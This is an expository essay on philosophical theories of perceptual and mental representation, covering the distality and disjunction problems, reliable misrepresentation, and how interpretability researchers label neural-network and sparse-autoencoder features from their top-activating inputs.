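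Requiring learning also seems to rule out representations produced by innate perceptual systems, according to the encyclopedia. A toad's preference for wormlike bars does not depend on learning, so under this requirement the firing of its T5.2 cells could represent something definite only if the toad could learn new triggers for them. Dretske seems to have dropped learning as a general requirement for content by 1988, which left him without an explanation of how innate systems represent distant things.

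### Size constancy

Schulte keeps Neander's definition but looks for the variety of stimuli within a single sense. Constancy mechanisms in perceptual systems keep a state the same when a property of the object stays the same but the stimulus at the sense organ changes. For example, a sheet of white paper looks white in sunlight and in a dim room, although it sends much more light to the eye in sunlight.

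Size constancy is easiest to explain with numbers. An object of height *h* at a distance *d* takes up an angle θ in the field of view, where:

h = 2d × tan(θ/2)

Schulte's example is an elongated object 1 centimetre high. Its retinal image covers 2 degrees when the object is far from the toad and 32 degrees when it is close, which correspond to distances of about 29 and 1.7 centimetres. The toad's visual system normally produces the same T5.2 response in both cases. An object about 16 centimetres high would also cover 32 degrees at the greater distance, so the toad cannot determine an object's size from the angle alone.

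Schulte concludes that no single type of retinal pattern is the normal cause of the response. He defines a normal cause as one that is present in every normal situation, and only the object meets this condition. The toad's visual system therefore has the function of responding to small elongated objects, but not to any particular retinal pattern.

Balthazar points out that the animal's ancestors must have used the mechanism, not just possessed it. Suppose a species had size constancy, but its prey always passed at the same distance while selection was shaping its vision. The same retinal pattern would then have been present, along with the prey, every time the response helped. Both would count as normal causes, even if later generations met prey at other distances. Schulte's argument therefore works only if the stimulus varied during the period of selection. Balthazar regards this as a minor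 complaint, and it probably is for a toad, whose ancestors must have met prey at many distances.

The list of retinal patterns is again harder to exclude, because *an image of 2 degrees with signs that the object is far, or an image of 32 degrees with signs that it is near, or ...* describes something that was present in every normal case. Schulte excludes it with a second condition, that a state represents its most natural normal cause, by which he means the least disjunctive one. His third condition settles ties in favour of the more immediate cause. In the potassium example, neither *red* nor *rich in potassium* is disjunctive, so the toad's state represents the red surface, which is the more immediate cause.

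The order of the conditions matters because if immediacy came first, the state would always represent something on the retina or in the brain. Constancy splits the nearer causes into a long list, which the second condition rules out. Only then is it safe to prefer the nearer of the remaining candidates.

### Garson's criticisms

Garson thinks Dretske had already provided what is right in Schulte's account. A constancy mechanism is one way of turning many stimuli into one state, and Schulte's argument that it gives the state a distal content is the one Dretske gave for any such arrangement. Schulte needs a further reason for insisting on constancy, and Garson finds none. He compares Schulte to someone who argues that knowledge requires *justified* true belief but gives only reasons why it requires true belief.

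Schulte could reply that his theory covers only perception, and that a state that sight, hearing and touch can each produce is not perceptual in his sense. Garson anticipates this and answers that the more general theory is better, other things being equal, because it shows what the two kinds of case have in common.

A more substantial reason for the restriction comes from a separate debate over which organisms have representations. Tyler Burge argued in 2010 that attributing representations to bacteria and plants explains nothing, and that representation begins with constancy. Schulte adopted this idea in 2015. It would explain why a bacterium's magnets represent nothing, distal or proximal. But Burge's criterion is controversial. Patrick Butlin suggests that sensory states can represent without constancy if the system that uses them has one process that generates behaviour and another that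 adjusts the behaviour to conditions. *Decoupling Accuracy from Fitness*, which defends constancy as a basis for distal content, acknowledges that Ned Block doubts whether genuine perception involves constancies.

Garson also objects that the preference for the least disjunctive cause is ad hoc. He agrees that it gives the right answer but sees no deeper principle behind it. Dretske, by contrast, added no principle to his theory and only observed that some animals can learn new signs. The contrast seems overstated, because Dretske still has to assume that the rat's state keeps one content as its triggers change, and this assumption serves much the same purpose as Schulte's preference.

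Finally, Garson says that the potassium example is a vertical problem, not a distality problem, because everyone agrees that the toad's state is about the insect and the question is whether it represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium. That classification may be correct, but a theory still has to answer the question. Dretske's approach may help, since by his standard an animal with only one way of detecting something does not clearly represent it. Many retinal patterns lead from the red surface to the toad's state, but the toad's only sign of potassium is the colour red.

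Garson recommends combining Neander's definition with Dretske's solution. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replies that the criticisms fail and that the combination faces two problems. The first is empirical. We would have to find out how many perceptual states can acquire new triggers without limit, and states in early vision are not obvious candidates. The second is that response functions may change. Many defenders of functions hold that learning can confer them. If so, a rat that has learned to use a smell may have acquired a mechanism with the function of responding to that smell, and Garson could no longer deny that such a function exists.

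### A single pattern behind the constancy

Balthazar's main objection is more fundamental than Garson's, because it concerns how constancy mechanisms work. Suppose two surfaces fill an animal's field of view. Surface A is white and reflects all the light that falls on it, and surface B is grey and reflects half. The light that reaches the eye from each surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. Early on, vision scientists proposed a simple mechanism that produces the response for white to whichever region sends the most light.

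| Lighting | Light falling on A | Light falling on B | Light from A | Light from B | Surface that looks white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright and even | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | A |
| Dim and even | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| Uneven | 3 | 9 | 3 | 4.5 | B |

In the first two cases the mechanism achieves constancy, because A looks white both times even though the light from it falls by half. In the third case the lighting is uneven and the mechanism produces an illusion. The first two cases share no single amount of light, but in both of them A sends more light than anything else in view. The animal's visual system achieves constancy by responding to this relation, so the relation was present whenever the response to white things helped the animal's ancestors.

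Schulte cannot exclude *the region that sends the most light* as disjunctive, because it is not a list of alternatives. If it is as natural as *white surface*, his third condition selects it because it is nearer.

He might say that a relation is less natural than a simple property of a surface. Balthazar answers that some relations, such as distance in space, are as natural as any property, and that the colour of a surface also depends on relations. Electrons in the material absorb light only if its energy matches the gap between two energy levels. In his example, a material with gaps of 2.2 and 3.0 electronvolts absorbs light of those energies and reflects the rest. One could instead identify the colour with the surface's overall disposition to reflect light. But very different physical structures can produce the same disposition, and some philosophers think this makes the disposition a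 disjunctive property.

The mechanism in the table is much simpler than any real visual system, but Balthazar uses it to model a general strategy in which the system finds some feature of the stimulus that stays the same when the surface does. Size constancy fits this pattern, since in both the 2-degree and 32-degree images the angle and the signs of distance together correspond to a height of 1 centimetre. More generally, whenever a state depends on its stimulus in a regular way, the stimuli that produce it have something in common, even if only that they produce it. The more systematic the mechanism, the easier it is to replace the list of stimuli with a short description.

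Dretske's solution is less exposed to this objection. A snake's image in the eye and the sound of its rattle in the ear share no obvious simple property apart from their source, and the rat may later learn to use a smell as well. But his solution covers fewer states. The toad's T5.2 cells belong to a visual pathway with largely innate preferences, and Schulte's account was meant to improve on Dretske's for states like theirs.

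### Conditions to check

The same problem arises for artificial networks, and Landau and Keren point it out for an activation that dogs produce. The conditions are definite enough to investigate in an animal or a machine, but whether a network's features meet any of them is a separate question.

For Neander's rule:

- Selection, or a process like it, favoured the system for producing the state in response to the object.
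- It favoured responding to the intermediate link as a means to responding to the object, and not the reverse.
- Nothing further back in the chain also meets these two conditions. If something does, as potassium may, the state represents that instead.

For Dretske's solution:

- At least two different kinds of stimulus from the object can each produce the state without the other. An experimenter can test this by blocking one route at a time.
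- The system can learn to produce the same state in response to new signs of the object, with no fixed limit on what those signs may be.

For Schulte's solution:

- The state stays the same when the object's property stays the same and the stimulus varies. For size, this means moving the object nearer and farther away. The behavioural tests in the 1978 toad study kept it at 7 centimetres, so they could not show size constancy.
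- The stimulus also varied in this way during the history that gave the system its function.
- No property of the stimulus that is as natural as the object's property was present in all the normal cases. To check this, one has to know how the mechanism works, and to have some standard of naturalness.
- No nearer cause outside the stimulus is equally natural and equally constant.

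## Whether a second cause is an error or part of the content

The disjunction problem remains even if a state represents something in the world rather than a pattern on the retina. Suppose a distant fox at dusk triggers a state that dogs usually trigger. A theory must explain why the state is then wrong, rather than correct with the content *dog or distant fox*. It can't do this by assuming that the state means *dog*, because that is what it has to explain.

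Ranking causes by how likely each is to produce the state would put dogs above the disjunction, but it would also put the retinal pattern above dogs. Philosophers have therefore tried other ways of separating the causes.

### Dretske's learning period

In 1981 Dretske proposed that a state acquires its content during a period of learning, and that errors begin afterwards. Suppose a teacher trains a child to tell real dogs from foxes, stuffed dogs and other lookalikes, in good light and with a clear view. By the end of training, a certain state in the child occurs only when a dog is present, so it indicates dogs in Dretske's strict sense. Its content is then fixed. If a fox later sets off the state, the state misrepresents the fox as a dog.

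Fodor's main objection, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is that a fox appearing at dusk on the last day of training would have set off the state too. So it seems just as fair to say that the child learned to respond to dogs or distant foxes, and happened to meet no foxes. Replying that the teacher was teaching her *dog* appeals to the teacher's intentions, which have contents of their own.

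Dretske could reply that only actual encounters matter. But if the probability of a dog given the state was one during training, the probability of a dog or a fox was also one, so the state also indicated *dog or fox*. He could add that the state represents the most specific thing it indicated, but that might be *dog nearby in good light*, which is too specific.

It is also hard to say when learning stops. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, points out that learners make mistakes throughout their training and that experts keep improving for decades. Hardly any state is perfectly correlated with its content at any stage. If Dretske relaxes the requirement of perfect correlation, as he did in later work, too many candidate contents meet it. A bird's feeding response might be correlated to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks. Each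 of these is also correlated with the reward, and simple reinforcement is sensitive only to such correlations.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own answer, which he first published in 1987, does not require a training period. He compares the causal laws that connect different things with the state. In outline, a state means X if:

1. it is a law that Xs cause the state;
2. if anything else causes the state, it does so only because Xs do, and not the other way round;
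3. this dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a fact about how the connections arose.

In the fox example, if dogs stopped causing the state, foxes would stop causing it too, because they cause it only because you mistake them for dogs. If foxes stopped causing it, perhaps because your eyesight improved, dogs would still cause it. The connection with foxes depends on the connection with dogs, but not vice versa, so the state means *dog* and the fox causes an error. The theory also deals with the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?", which can bring dogs to mind only because dogs themselves can.

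The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's. A bell makes a trained dog salivate only because food did so first. But after training, the bell would not immediately lose its effect if food stopped making the dog salivate, so the bell's effect does not depend on food's in the way the condition requires.

It is hard to explain why a fox's ability to set off the state should depend, in the required way, on a dog's ability to do so. The state is presumably some event in the brain, and light from a fox can produce it whatever dogs do. Suppose that breeders changed the look of dogs so much that dogs no longer set off the state. A distant fox would send the same light to your eye as before and would presumably still set it off. Fodor gets the right result only if we instead imagine that you stop taking doglike things for dogs, but "taking something for a dog" already describes a state with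 content.

A defender can reply that the theory only has to say which pattern of dependence is enough for content, and that science can explain the pattern. That seems fair, but we would still need a reason to believe the pattern exists, and the obvious reason is the one that mentions content.

Another problem for the theory is that a microelectrode can produce a brain state independently of dogs, so the second condition fails, perhaps for nearly every state in the brain. The distality problem also returns. If dogs produced the state only through a single retinal pattern, the connection with dogs would depend on the connection with the pattern, and the state would mean the pattern. If many patterns and sounds produced it, no single connection would be basic, and the state would have no content under the theory's conditions.

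### Normal conditions and functions

Another approach counts only what causes the state under normal conditions, such as good light, a suitable distance and a clear view. This excludes the fox at dusk. The encyclopedia suggests that if you confuse foxes with dogs even close up in good light, you may represent members of the dog family, which includes foxes, rather than dogs.

Fodor objects that a state's content, if fixed in good light, need not stay the same at dusk. The state could mean *dog* in one set of conditions and *dog or fox* in another. Appealing to function answers this objection better than appealing to conditions alone, because a state could keep the function of responding to dogs in poor light, much as lungs keep their function under water.

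But the function has to concern dogs in particular. The encyclopedia's example is rabbits with neurons that fire when a dog appears and make the rabbit freeze. Rabbits that froze at anything doglike would have survived just as well, so selection could equally be said to have favoured a response to doglike things. Millikan and Neander have both replied that the dogs, not their look-alikes, were eating the rabbits. Nicholas Agar responds that, in that case, what mattered was being a predator of a certain sort. Millikan and Neander's reply therefore excludes harmless look-alikes, but it does so by moving the content towards whatever helps or harms the animal. This suits Millikan's theory better than Neander's later one, on which a toad's state represents visible shape and movement.

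Fodor also doubts that natural selection works on anything as specific as one neuron's response to dogs, let alone to cars or film stars. Many philosophers prefer functions that an animal acquires by learning, but then they have to say exactly what the animal learned.

### Altschul's defence of Burge

Tyler Burge defends a different historical view, which he calls anti-individualism, on which what a perceptual state represents depends partly on how the perceptual system interacted with its home environment, usually the one in which it evolved. The system's function is to represent that environment accurately, and Burge denies that this reduces to any biological function. He complains that philosophers pose the disjunction problem without looking at the psychology of perception.

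Altschul (2015), in *Burge on Perception and the Disjunction Problem*, thinks this complaint is not enough. Burge says a frog represents something like a moving body of a certain size and shape. One can still ask why the content is not *moving body, or row of still bodies arranged to look like one*. In a world where such rows hardly occur, a frog does equally well whichever content we assign, so we cannot use biology to decide between them. Altschul looks for an answer in Burge's account of how vision works.

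His example is a visible edge between a lighter and a darker area. Either a shadow or a change of material or colour can produce such an edge. In our world, shadows tend to have fuzzy edges, while changes of material tend to have sharp ones. The visual system has evolved to follow this regularity, so it normally represents a sharp edge as a change in the surface. It can therefore misrepresent the edge of an unusually sharp spotlight as a change in the surface. Someone who favours disjunctive contents would say that the state represents *a change in the surface or a misleading light*, so the spotlight causes no error.

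Altschul then imagines two people, Fred and Twin Fred, whose experiences and behaviour are exactly alike. Fred comes from our world, and Twin Fred from one where shadows have sharp edges and changes of material have fuzzy ones. Someone moves Twin Fred, without his knowing, to stand beside Fred and look at a pavement with a sharp-edged puddle in one corner.

| | Fred | Twin Fred |
|---|---|---|
| Content on Burge's view | a change in the surface (correct) | an even surface (wrong) |
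| Disjunctive content | a change in the surface, or a misleading light (correct) | an even surface, or a misleading change (correct) |

Burge's view implies that Twin Fred is wrong, because his visual system evolved to follow a different regularity. If the contents are disjunctive, both men are right. Altschul concludes that such contents are incompatible with anti-individualism.

One objection is that the puddle is ordinary in our world, so it isn't a "misleading change" and doesn't make Twin Fred's disjunction true. Altschul replies that what counts as misleading depends on the perceiver's home environment. In Twin Fred's environment, a change of material with a sharp edge is the sort of thing that would mislead him.

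Even if this reply works, the conclusion is conditional, as Altschul says. Anyone who doubts that Twin Fred is mistaken has been given no reason to change her mind. One could also accept that history fixes content but hold that this content is a disjunction. Burge's further claim that only regular causes count excludes the disjunction. That claim would exclude a rare spotlight from the content, but it would do less to exclude foxes for an animal that regularly met them at dusk.

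### Errors the system can correct

The theories so far mostly explain a state's content by its past. Buckner instead explains it by how the state would change if the animal went on learning. Suppose a state currently indicates some cluster of features. On this account, its content in a given environment is the property it would most probably come to indicate better if properly working error-correcting learning altered it.

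Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo and exclaimed, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past gives no clear reason to say that she represented cats alone. But she would very probably learn the difference with more experience, as other children do. On Buckner's theory, her state already represented cats alone, so she was wrong about the tiger.

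This may look circular, since the child would have to know what her state represents in order to notice the error. Buckner answers that she only has to notice a failed prediction. If someone takes a plastic decoy for a duck, he expects quacking and feathers. When they don't appear, he may give more weight to quacking the next time. The future doesn't have to affect the present, because he compares each prediction with what he perceives at the time. A change for the worse will lead to more failed predictions and tend not to last.

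Buckner illustrates the process with Gluck and Myers's neural network model of the hippocampus. The network predicts its own next input and adjusts its connections when the prediction fails. Its middle layer has fewer units than its input, so it cannot record everything separately. It learns to group things that predict the same outcomes and separate things that predict different ones.

Buckner also reports an experiment he ran with Bugnyar and Reber on ravens, which guard the food they hide more carefully when another raven can see them. Sceptics had argued that ravens might respond only to the direction of another bird's gaze. The researchers first taught ravens to look through a peephole to find food that a person was hiding. Later, the ravens hid food themselves while the peephole was open and a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when they could see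 another raven watching, although there was no gaze to respond to. Buckner takes their ability to learn a new sign of seeing as evidence that they represented *seeing* all along, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

On this theory, a frog that goes on snapping at pellets whatever happens lacks this kind of content, though Buckner allows that it may have a simpler kind. The theory also has difficulty with foxes that are too far away for your eyes to distinguish from dogs, because your state will respond to both however much you learn. Buckner suggests that one of the statistical theories, such as Rupert's or Usher's, could be used to determine what the state indicates once learning can do no more. The distant foxes may then count as errors, but because of the statistics rather than your ability to correct yourself.

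### When a disjunctive content is correct

A disjunctive content can still be correct. Altschul calls one benign when there are good empirical grounds for assigning the whole disjunction rather than one part of it, as there may be when a perceiver does not discriminate between two things. He contrasts this with a disjunction whose only effect is to turn an apparent error into a success.

Jade is plausibly a case where the second cause is part of the content rather than an error. Before chemists could tell jadeite from nephrite, people called both of them jade, and it would be odd to say they were wrong about one. Fodor's theory has trouble even here, because neither connection is more basic. The minerals were indistinguishable, so neither could stop causing the thought *jade* unless the other stopped too.

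Foxes eat rabbits, as dogs do. Suppose both animals set off the same state in a rabbit, close up and in good light, and freezing saved the rabbit's ancestors from both. Then there is no reason to count the rabbit's response to a fox as a mistake. *Dog or fox* would be a fair description of the state's content, although *predator of roughly that shape* might be better. A person who takes a fox for a dog and whistles to it is in a different position, because she expects it to come and can learn from her mistake when it runs away.

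It therefore matters whether both causes were regularly present when the state acquired its content, whether the response suited them both, and whether the system would distinguish them given the chance. These tests can give conflicting results. A pellet is no use to a frog, which suggests an error, but the frog never learns to ignore pellets, so on Buckner's theory it does not make the sort of error the child made at the zoo. Polysemantic features in neural networks will need similar tests.

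### States that are wrong every time

Most of these answers start from circumstances in which the state is accurate and treat errors as departures from them. But a state might be inaccurate every time it occurs, even under normal conditions. Mendelovici calls this reliable misrepresentation in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation* (2012). She compares it to a test that gives the same person much the same score each time but does not measure what its designers intended.

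Colour is her main example. Some philosophers think that physical objects do not have the colours we see. If they are right, your experience of a tomato as red is always false. The experience is still consistent, because it depends on the tomato's surface reflectance, the proportion of light that the surface reflects at each wavelength.

Consistent error is a different problem from the disjunction problem, which concerns occasional mistakes. Solving the disjunction problem does not help, because a consistent error can be useful. You can find your car in a car park by looking for something red, even if the car isn't really red, and your ancestors could have found fruit in the same way. On a theory based on selected functions, the state they relied on would therefore represent the reflectance that helped them, and so would be accurate. The theory could allow for error if objects used to be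 coloured and then stopped being so, but this is far-fetched, and selection would eventually change the content to match the new cause.

Fodor's theory does no better. If nothing is red, then redness does not cause the state in the actual world, but reflectances still do, so their effect on it does not seem to depend on redness.

Mendelovici argues that a theory of representation should not rule out reliable misrepresentation in advance, though she does not claim in this paper that it occurs. If a theory did rule it out, you could infer that some things are red just from knowing that you have experiences of red and that they are useful, without examining the surface of a tomato. She also thinks that reliable misrepresentation could explain some patterns of success and failure. For example, we can recognise a dictionary in the dark by its weight, but may wrongly infer that it would be hard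 to lift on the moon. Perhaps this is because we experience heaviness as a property of the dictionary itself, when we are detecting a relation between the dictionary and the Earth.

The first argument is less damaging than it looks. If experiences of red represent a reflectance, the theory implies only that some things have that reflectance, which nobody doubts. The conclusion is surprising only if the experiences represent something else, so the dispute is about what colour experience represents.

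### The colour objection to Neander

Mendelovici and Bourget address that question in criticising Neander. On her theory, colour perception represents surface reflectances because the visual system has the function of responding to them. They argue that the contents of colour experience do not match reflectances in structure. We see certain shades of red and violet as more like each other than either is like yellow, but the reflectances for those shades of red and violet are each closer to the one for yellow than to each other.

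They also see a mismatch in quality. When you look at a tomato, you seem to see a simple quality spread over its surface, not a disposition to reflect light. The experience doesn't lead you to form beliefs about reflectance either.

Neander accepts that the structures differ and that words such as "red" may not refer to reflectances, but she still holds that colour perception represents reflectances. If colour states do not mirror the relations among reflectances, however, her clause about analogs does not apply to them, and her theory assigns no content to the state for a shade that was absent during selection, such as Hume's missing shade of blue. She dismisses Hume's case as too far-fetched to matter, but Mendelovici and Bourget think some neon colours, or even everyday ones, may have been absent too.

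She has a better reply to the point about structure. The similarity of red and violet may belong to the states rather than to what they represent. Mendelovici and Bourget note that, on a standard model of colour vision, both states involve activity in the same "red channel". The point about quality is harder to answer in this way, because it rests on how colours appear to us. It is a much stronger objection to a theory of conscious experience than to an account of what a toad's cells represent.

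### Angles and ellipses

Colour is a difficult test case because people disagree about what colours are, so Rubner (2023), in *Theories of perceptual content and cases of reliable spatial misperception*, uses shapes. In experiments by Nundy and colleagues, people rotated a line until it seemed to continue one arm of an angle. The errors in their settings showed that they saw acute angles as slightly larger than they were and obtuse angles as slightly smaller. Hibbard and colleagues found a similar error with ellipses, even when people could use both eyes to judge the surface's slant.

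| What is there | How it looks, approximately |
|---|---|
| An angle of 30° | 33° |
| An angle of 150° | 147° |
| An ellipse 0.87 times as tall as it is wide | A circle |
| A circle | An ellipse 1.13 times as tall as it is wide |

So angles of 30°, not 33°, normally cause the state that represents 33°. Fodor's theory requires a law connecting 33° angles with that state, but there seems to be none. A function-based theory requires the state to have the function of carrying information about 33° angles, but it is hard to see why the state would have a function it never performs. One also cannot say that the environment has changed, because the leading explanation of the error is that our visual system adapted to a stable environment.

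Catherine Howe and Dale Purves give that explanation for the ellipses. Much of what we see lies on the ground, and a line that runs away from us along the ground produces a fairly upright line on the retina, shortened by perspective. An upright line on the retina therefore tends to come from a longer object than a horizontal line of the same length. If the visual system allows for this, it will make upright lines look too long when they are not running away from us.

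Rubner proposes to extend the existing theories, not to replace them. In his version of the function-based theory, a state represents a magnitude F if:

- it has the function of carrying information about things that are approximately F;
- it is correlated, as a matter of law, with a magnitude G of the same kind that is approximately F;
- something explains why Gs are correlated with states that represent F.

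He suggests a margin of 3° for angles, about the largest error that Nundy and colleagues found, and the difference between 33° and 30° is within it. For the ellipses he suggests a margin of 0.15, and the difference between 1 and 0.87 is 0.13. Work like that of Howe and Purves would supply the explanation in the third condition. When F and G are the same, the original theory applies unchanged.

The margin alone does not select a single content, because 31° and 32° are also within 3° of 30°. Rubner considers a related objection and replaces the margin with a curve that gives the size of the error for each angle. At 30° the curve gives an error of 3°, so the content is 33°. But psychologists obtained the curve by finding out how angles look to people, so it records the content of each state without explaining why the state has that content. The third condition also mentions states that represent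 F, so the theory seems to assume what it has to explain.

Marc Artiga has suggested that such states are by-products of a system that usually gets things right. Rubner replies that this does not explain how a by-product gets its content, and that the system for perceiving angles seems to be wrong most of the time.

A defender of the original theories could instead question whether the angle state is wrong. The evidence comes from how people line up an angle with a separate line. Perhaps the state represents 30° correctly and the error arises in the comparison. To rule this out, one would have to examine how the visual system uses the state, not just what produces it.

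## How network features are labelled from the inputs that activate them

Neuroscientists were naming cells after the stimuli that most excited them long before anyone labelled parts of an artificial network. Face cells, for example, are neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects. They form clusters, called face patches, in the inferotemporal cortex, a large brain region that helps to recognise objects. Researchers thought the patches process faces specifically, so they studied them almost entirely with pictures of faces.

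### What face cells respond to

The name "face cell" describes a cell's strongest responses better than its weaker ones. Ponce, Livingstone and Kreiman point out that face cells also respond somewhat to clocks, fruit and single eyes. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific* (2023), Vinken, Prince and colleagues analysed how cells in and around the face patches of macaques responded to hundreds of objects that were not faces. A cell's pattern of stronger and weaker responses to these objects predicted how much more strongly it responded to faces than to other objects. Colour and simple shape did not explain this connection, but information from artificial networks trained on objects in general did.

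Vinken and colleagues concluded that each cell responds to an object's position along some direction in a general space of objects. Faces lie far along that direction, so they excite the cell most, but the cell also distinguishes among objects that are clearly not faces. They criticise the practice of studying only the most effective stimulus.

Pictures of everyday objects that seem to contain a face provide another test. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), Sharma, Vinken and colleagues found that face cells responded selectively to such pictures but did not require a facelike arrangement. The response came mainly from the parts that served as "eyes", which look like ordinary object parts when seen alone. People, by contrast, relied mainly on the whole arrangement.

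A more recent experiment gives the old name some support. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) showed three macaques 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They calculated the direction in which each cell's response increased, separately for faces and for other objects. The two directions agreed between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, as expected if the cells used a general code. After that, the direction for faces changed, and in 62 percent of the cells in one patch it clearly reversed along the two main dimensions of the space. The cells also began to respond to details that distinguish one face from another. These changes did not occur when the picture showed another object.

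Face cells process faces in a special way, but listing the stimuli that excite them most would not show how. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told The Transmitter that researchers should give up strict definitions of tuning, under which a cell has a fixed response to certain stimuli.

### From the top-activating inputs to a label

Researchers label network features in much the same way as earlier researchers named cells. The usual procedure has five steps:

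1. Run the model on a large body of text and record the feature's activation on every token.
2. Collect the passages on which the activation is highest, and mark the most active tokens.
3. Ask a person or a language model to describe briefly what the passages have in common. The description is the label.
4. Give the label, without the activations, to a second person or model, who predicts where the feature will be active in other passages.
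5. Score the predictions against the real activations.

*DECODE* (2026) gives two examples of the third step. If a feature is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the label would be something like *mathematics*. If it is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the label would be *misspellings*, since the words have nothing in common except that they are misspelled.

Language models now do most of the labelling, because an autoencoder may have between a hundred thousand and ten million features (*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, 2026). Using them is also cheap, at about $50 for 540 features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), of which $45 went on scoring.

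There are three common ways to score a label. In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. In detection, the scorer reads a whole passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the passage has certain words marked, and the scorer decides whether the label fits those words. Researchers can report detection and fuzzing results as balanced accuracy:

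balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active examples accepted + share of inactive examples rejected)

Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, however rare the feature's activity is.

In image networks, a researcher can also check a label by generating new images that fit it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a method that captions the images that activate a neuron most, generates images from each caption, and keeps the caption whose image activates the neuron most. This tests whether images that fit the label activate the neuron, but the method still uses only the strongest responses.

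### A feature whose top inputs mislead

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a million tokens, including 1,000 tokens of kind X and 20,000 of kind Y. One feature is active on 950 of the X tokens, 4,000 of the Y tokens and 50 others. Its highest activations are all on X tokens.

A list of the top-activating inputs therefore contains only X, and the label will be "X". X is also the feature's most reliable producer, since an X token activates it with probability 0.95 and a Y token with probability 0.20. But X accounts for 19 percent of the feature's 5,000 activations and Y for 80 percent, so a token that activates the feature is about four times as likely to be Y as X.

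Researchers describe this difference in terms of precision and recall. A label's precision is the share of inputs fitting the label on which the feature is active. Its recall is the share of the feature's activations that fit the label. For a label that names a possible cause, these are the forward and backward probabilities that gave two readings of "most reliable". A further measure, F1, combines them:

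F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table below gives the figures for this feature. For the last column, each token is a separate example, and active and inactive tokens are drawn at random.

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Y | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| X or Y | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.99 |

The score depends heavily on which examples the researcher uses. If the active examples all come from the top of the range, the label "X" gets a balanced accuracy of almost 1, because every active example is an X and hardly any inactive ones are. If they come from the whole range, the same label scores 0.59.

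Even when the whole range is sampled, a test with random inactive examples gives high scores for good recall, and poor precision lowers the score only slightly. "Y" scores 0.89 even though the feature is inactive on four out of five Y tokens. Those 16,000 inactive Y tokens are only 1.6 percent of all inactive tokens, so a random sample will contain few of them. If the inactive examples were all Y tokens, the score would fall to 0.40.

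*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to avoid both problems. It gives the labelling model up to ten of the top-activating examples, plus five from each quarter of the range of activations. Some of its inactive examples are deliberately hard, because a feature with a similar direction is active on them. Suppose our feature activates more strongly on every X token than on any other token. The top quarter then contains all 950 X tokens and 300 others, and the remaining quarters contain no X. A set of 30 examples chosen this way would have about 14 X tokens and 16 others, nearly all Y.

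The obvious label would then be "X or Y", but some tests penalize such labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has a language model judge whether a feature is monosemantic, meaning that it carries a single content. The instructions call for a low score if a label lists different meanings, even when every example fits one of them. This is a reasonable way to find features with simple labels, but using it to decide what a feature represents would rule out disjunctive contents without an argument.

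Perhaps neither "Y" nor "X or Y" is the best label, because the 4,000 active Y tokens may share something that the other 16,000 lack. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never occurs in the data without "Hello" before it, the label will probably be just "Tom", and it will get a perfect score because the data contain no example that could reveal the mistake.

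### The interpretability illusion in BERT

A neuron's label can depend heavily on the choice of data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the language model BERT and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in its last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora questions asked about the meanings of songs, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as the Battle of Britain, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Any one of these three datasets alone would have suggested a clear but misleading label.

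To see how common this was, the researchers mixed top-ten lists with random sets of ten sentences and looked for a pattern in each, without knowing which kind of set they were reading. Both annotators found a pattern in:

- 80 percent of the 25 lists for neurons;
- 82 percent of the 33 lists for directions chosen at random;
- 14 percent of the 29 random sets of sentences.

The samples are small, but the gap between the lists and the random sets is large. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

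The researchers offered three explanations. Each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences that most strongly activate a direction differ between datasets. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the top ten sentences for any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators also sometimes make mistakes. The second explanation is the most troubling for labels, because it implies that top-activating inputs can share a clear pattern even if the model makes no special use of that direction. The result for random directions supports this second explanation.

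The study examined neurons and random directions in BERT, an old model, not sparse-autoencoder units. Its advice to try several datasets still applies to any feature, because a list of top inputs can include only inputs that are in the dataset.

### Testing labels across the whole range

In many evaluations, people judge whether a label fits the images that activate a neuron most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall. They instead tested how well labels predict a neuron's activations across all the images in a standard dataset.

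Researchers chose 100 neurons at random from each of two image-recognition networks and labelled each neuron by five methods. They scored each label by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of what the label described. For each label, crowd workers picked out the images that fitted it from a set of 90, with two workers judging each image. The researchers chose more of the images likely to affect the score and corrected for this in the calculation. They also combined the workers' judgments by a statistical method that allowed for mistakes. These two steps reduced the cost from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

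| Method | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.120 |

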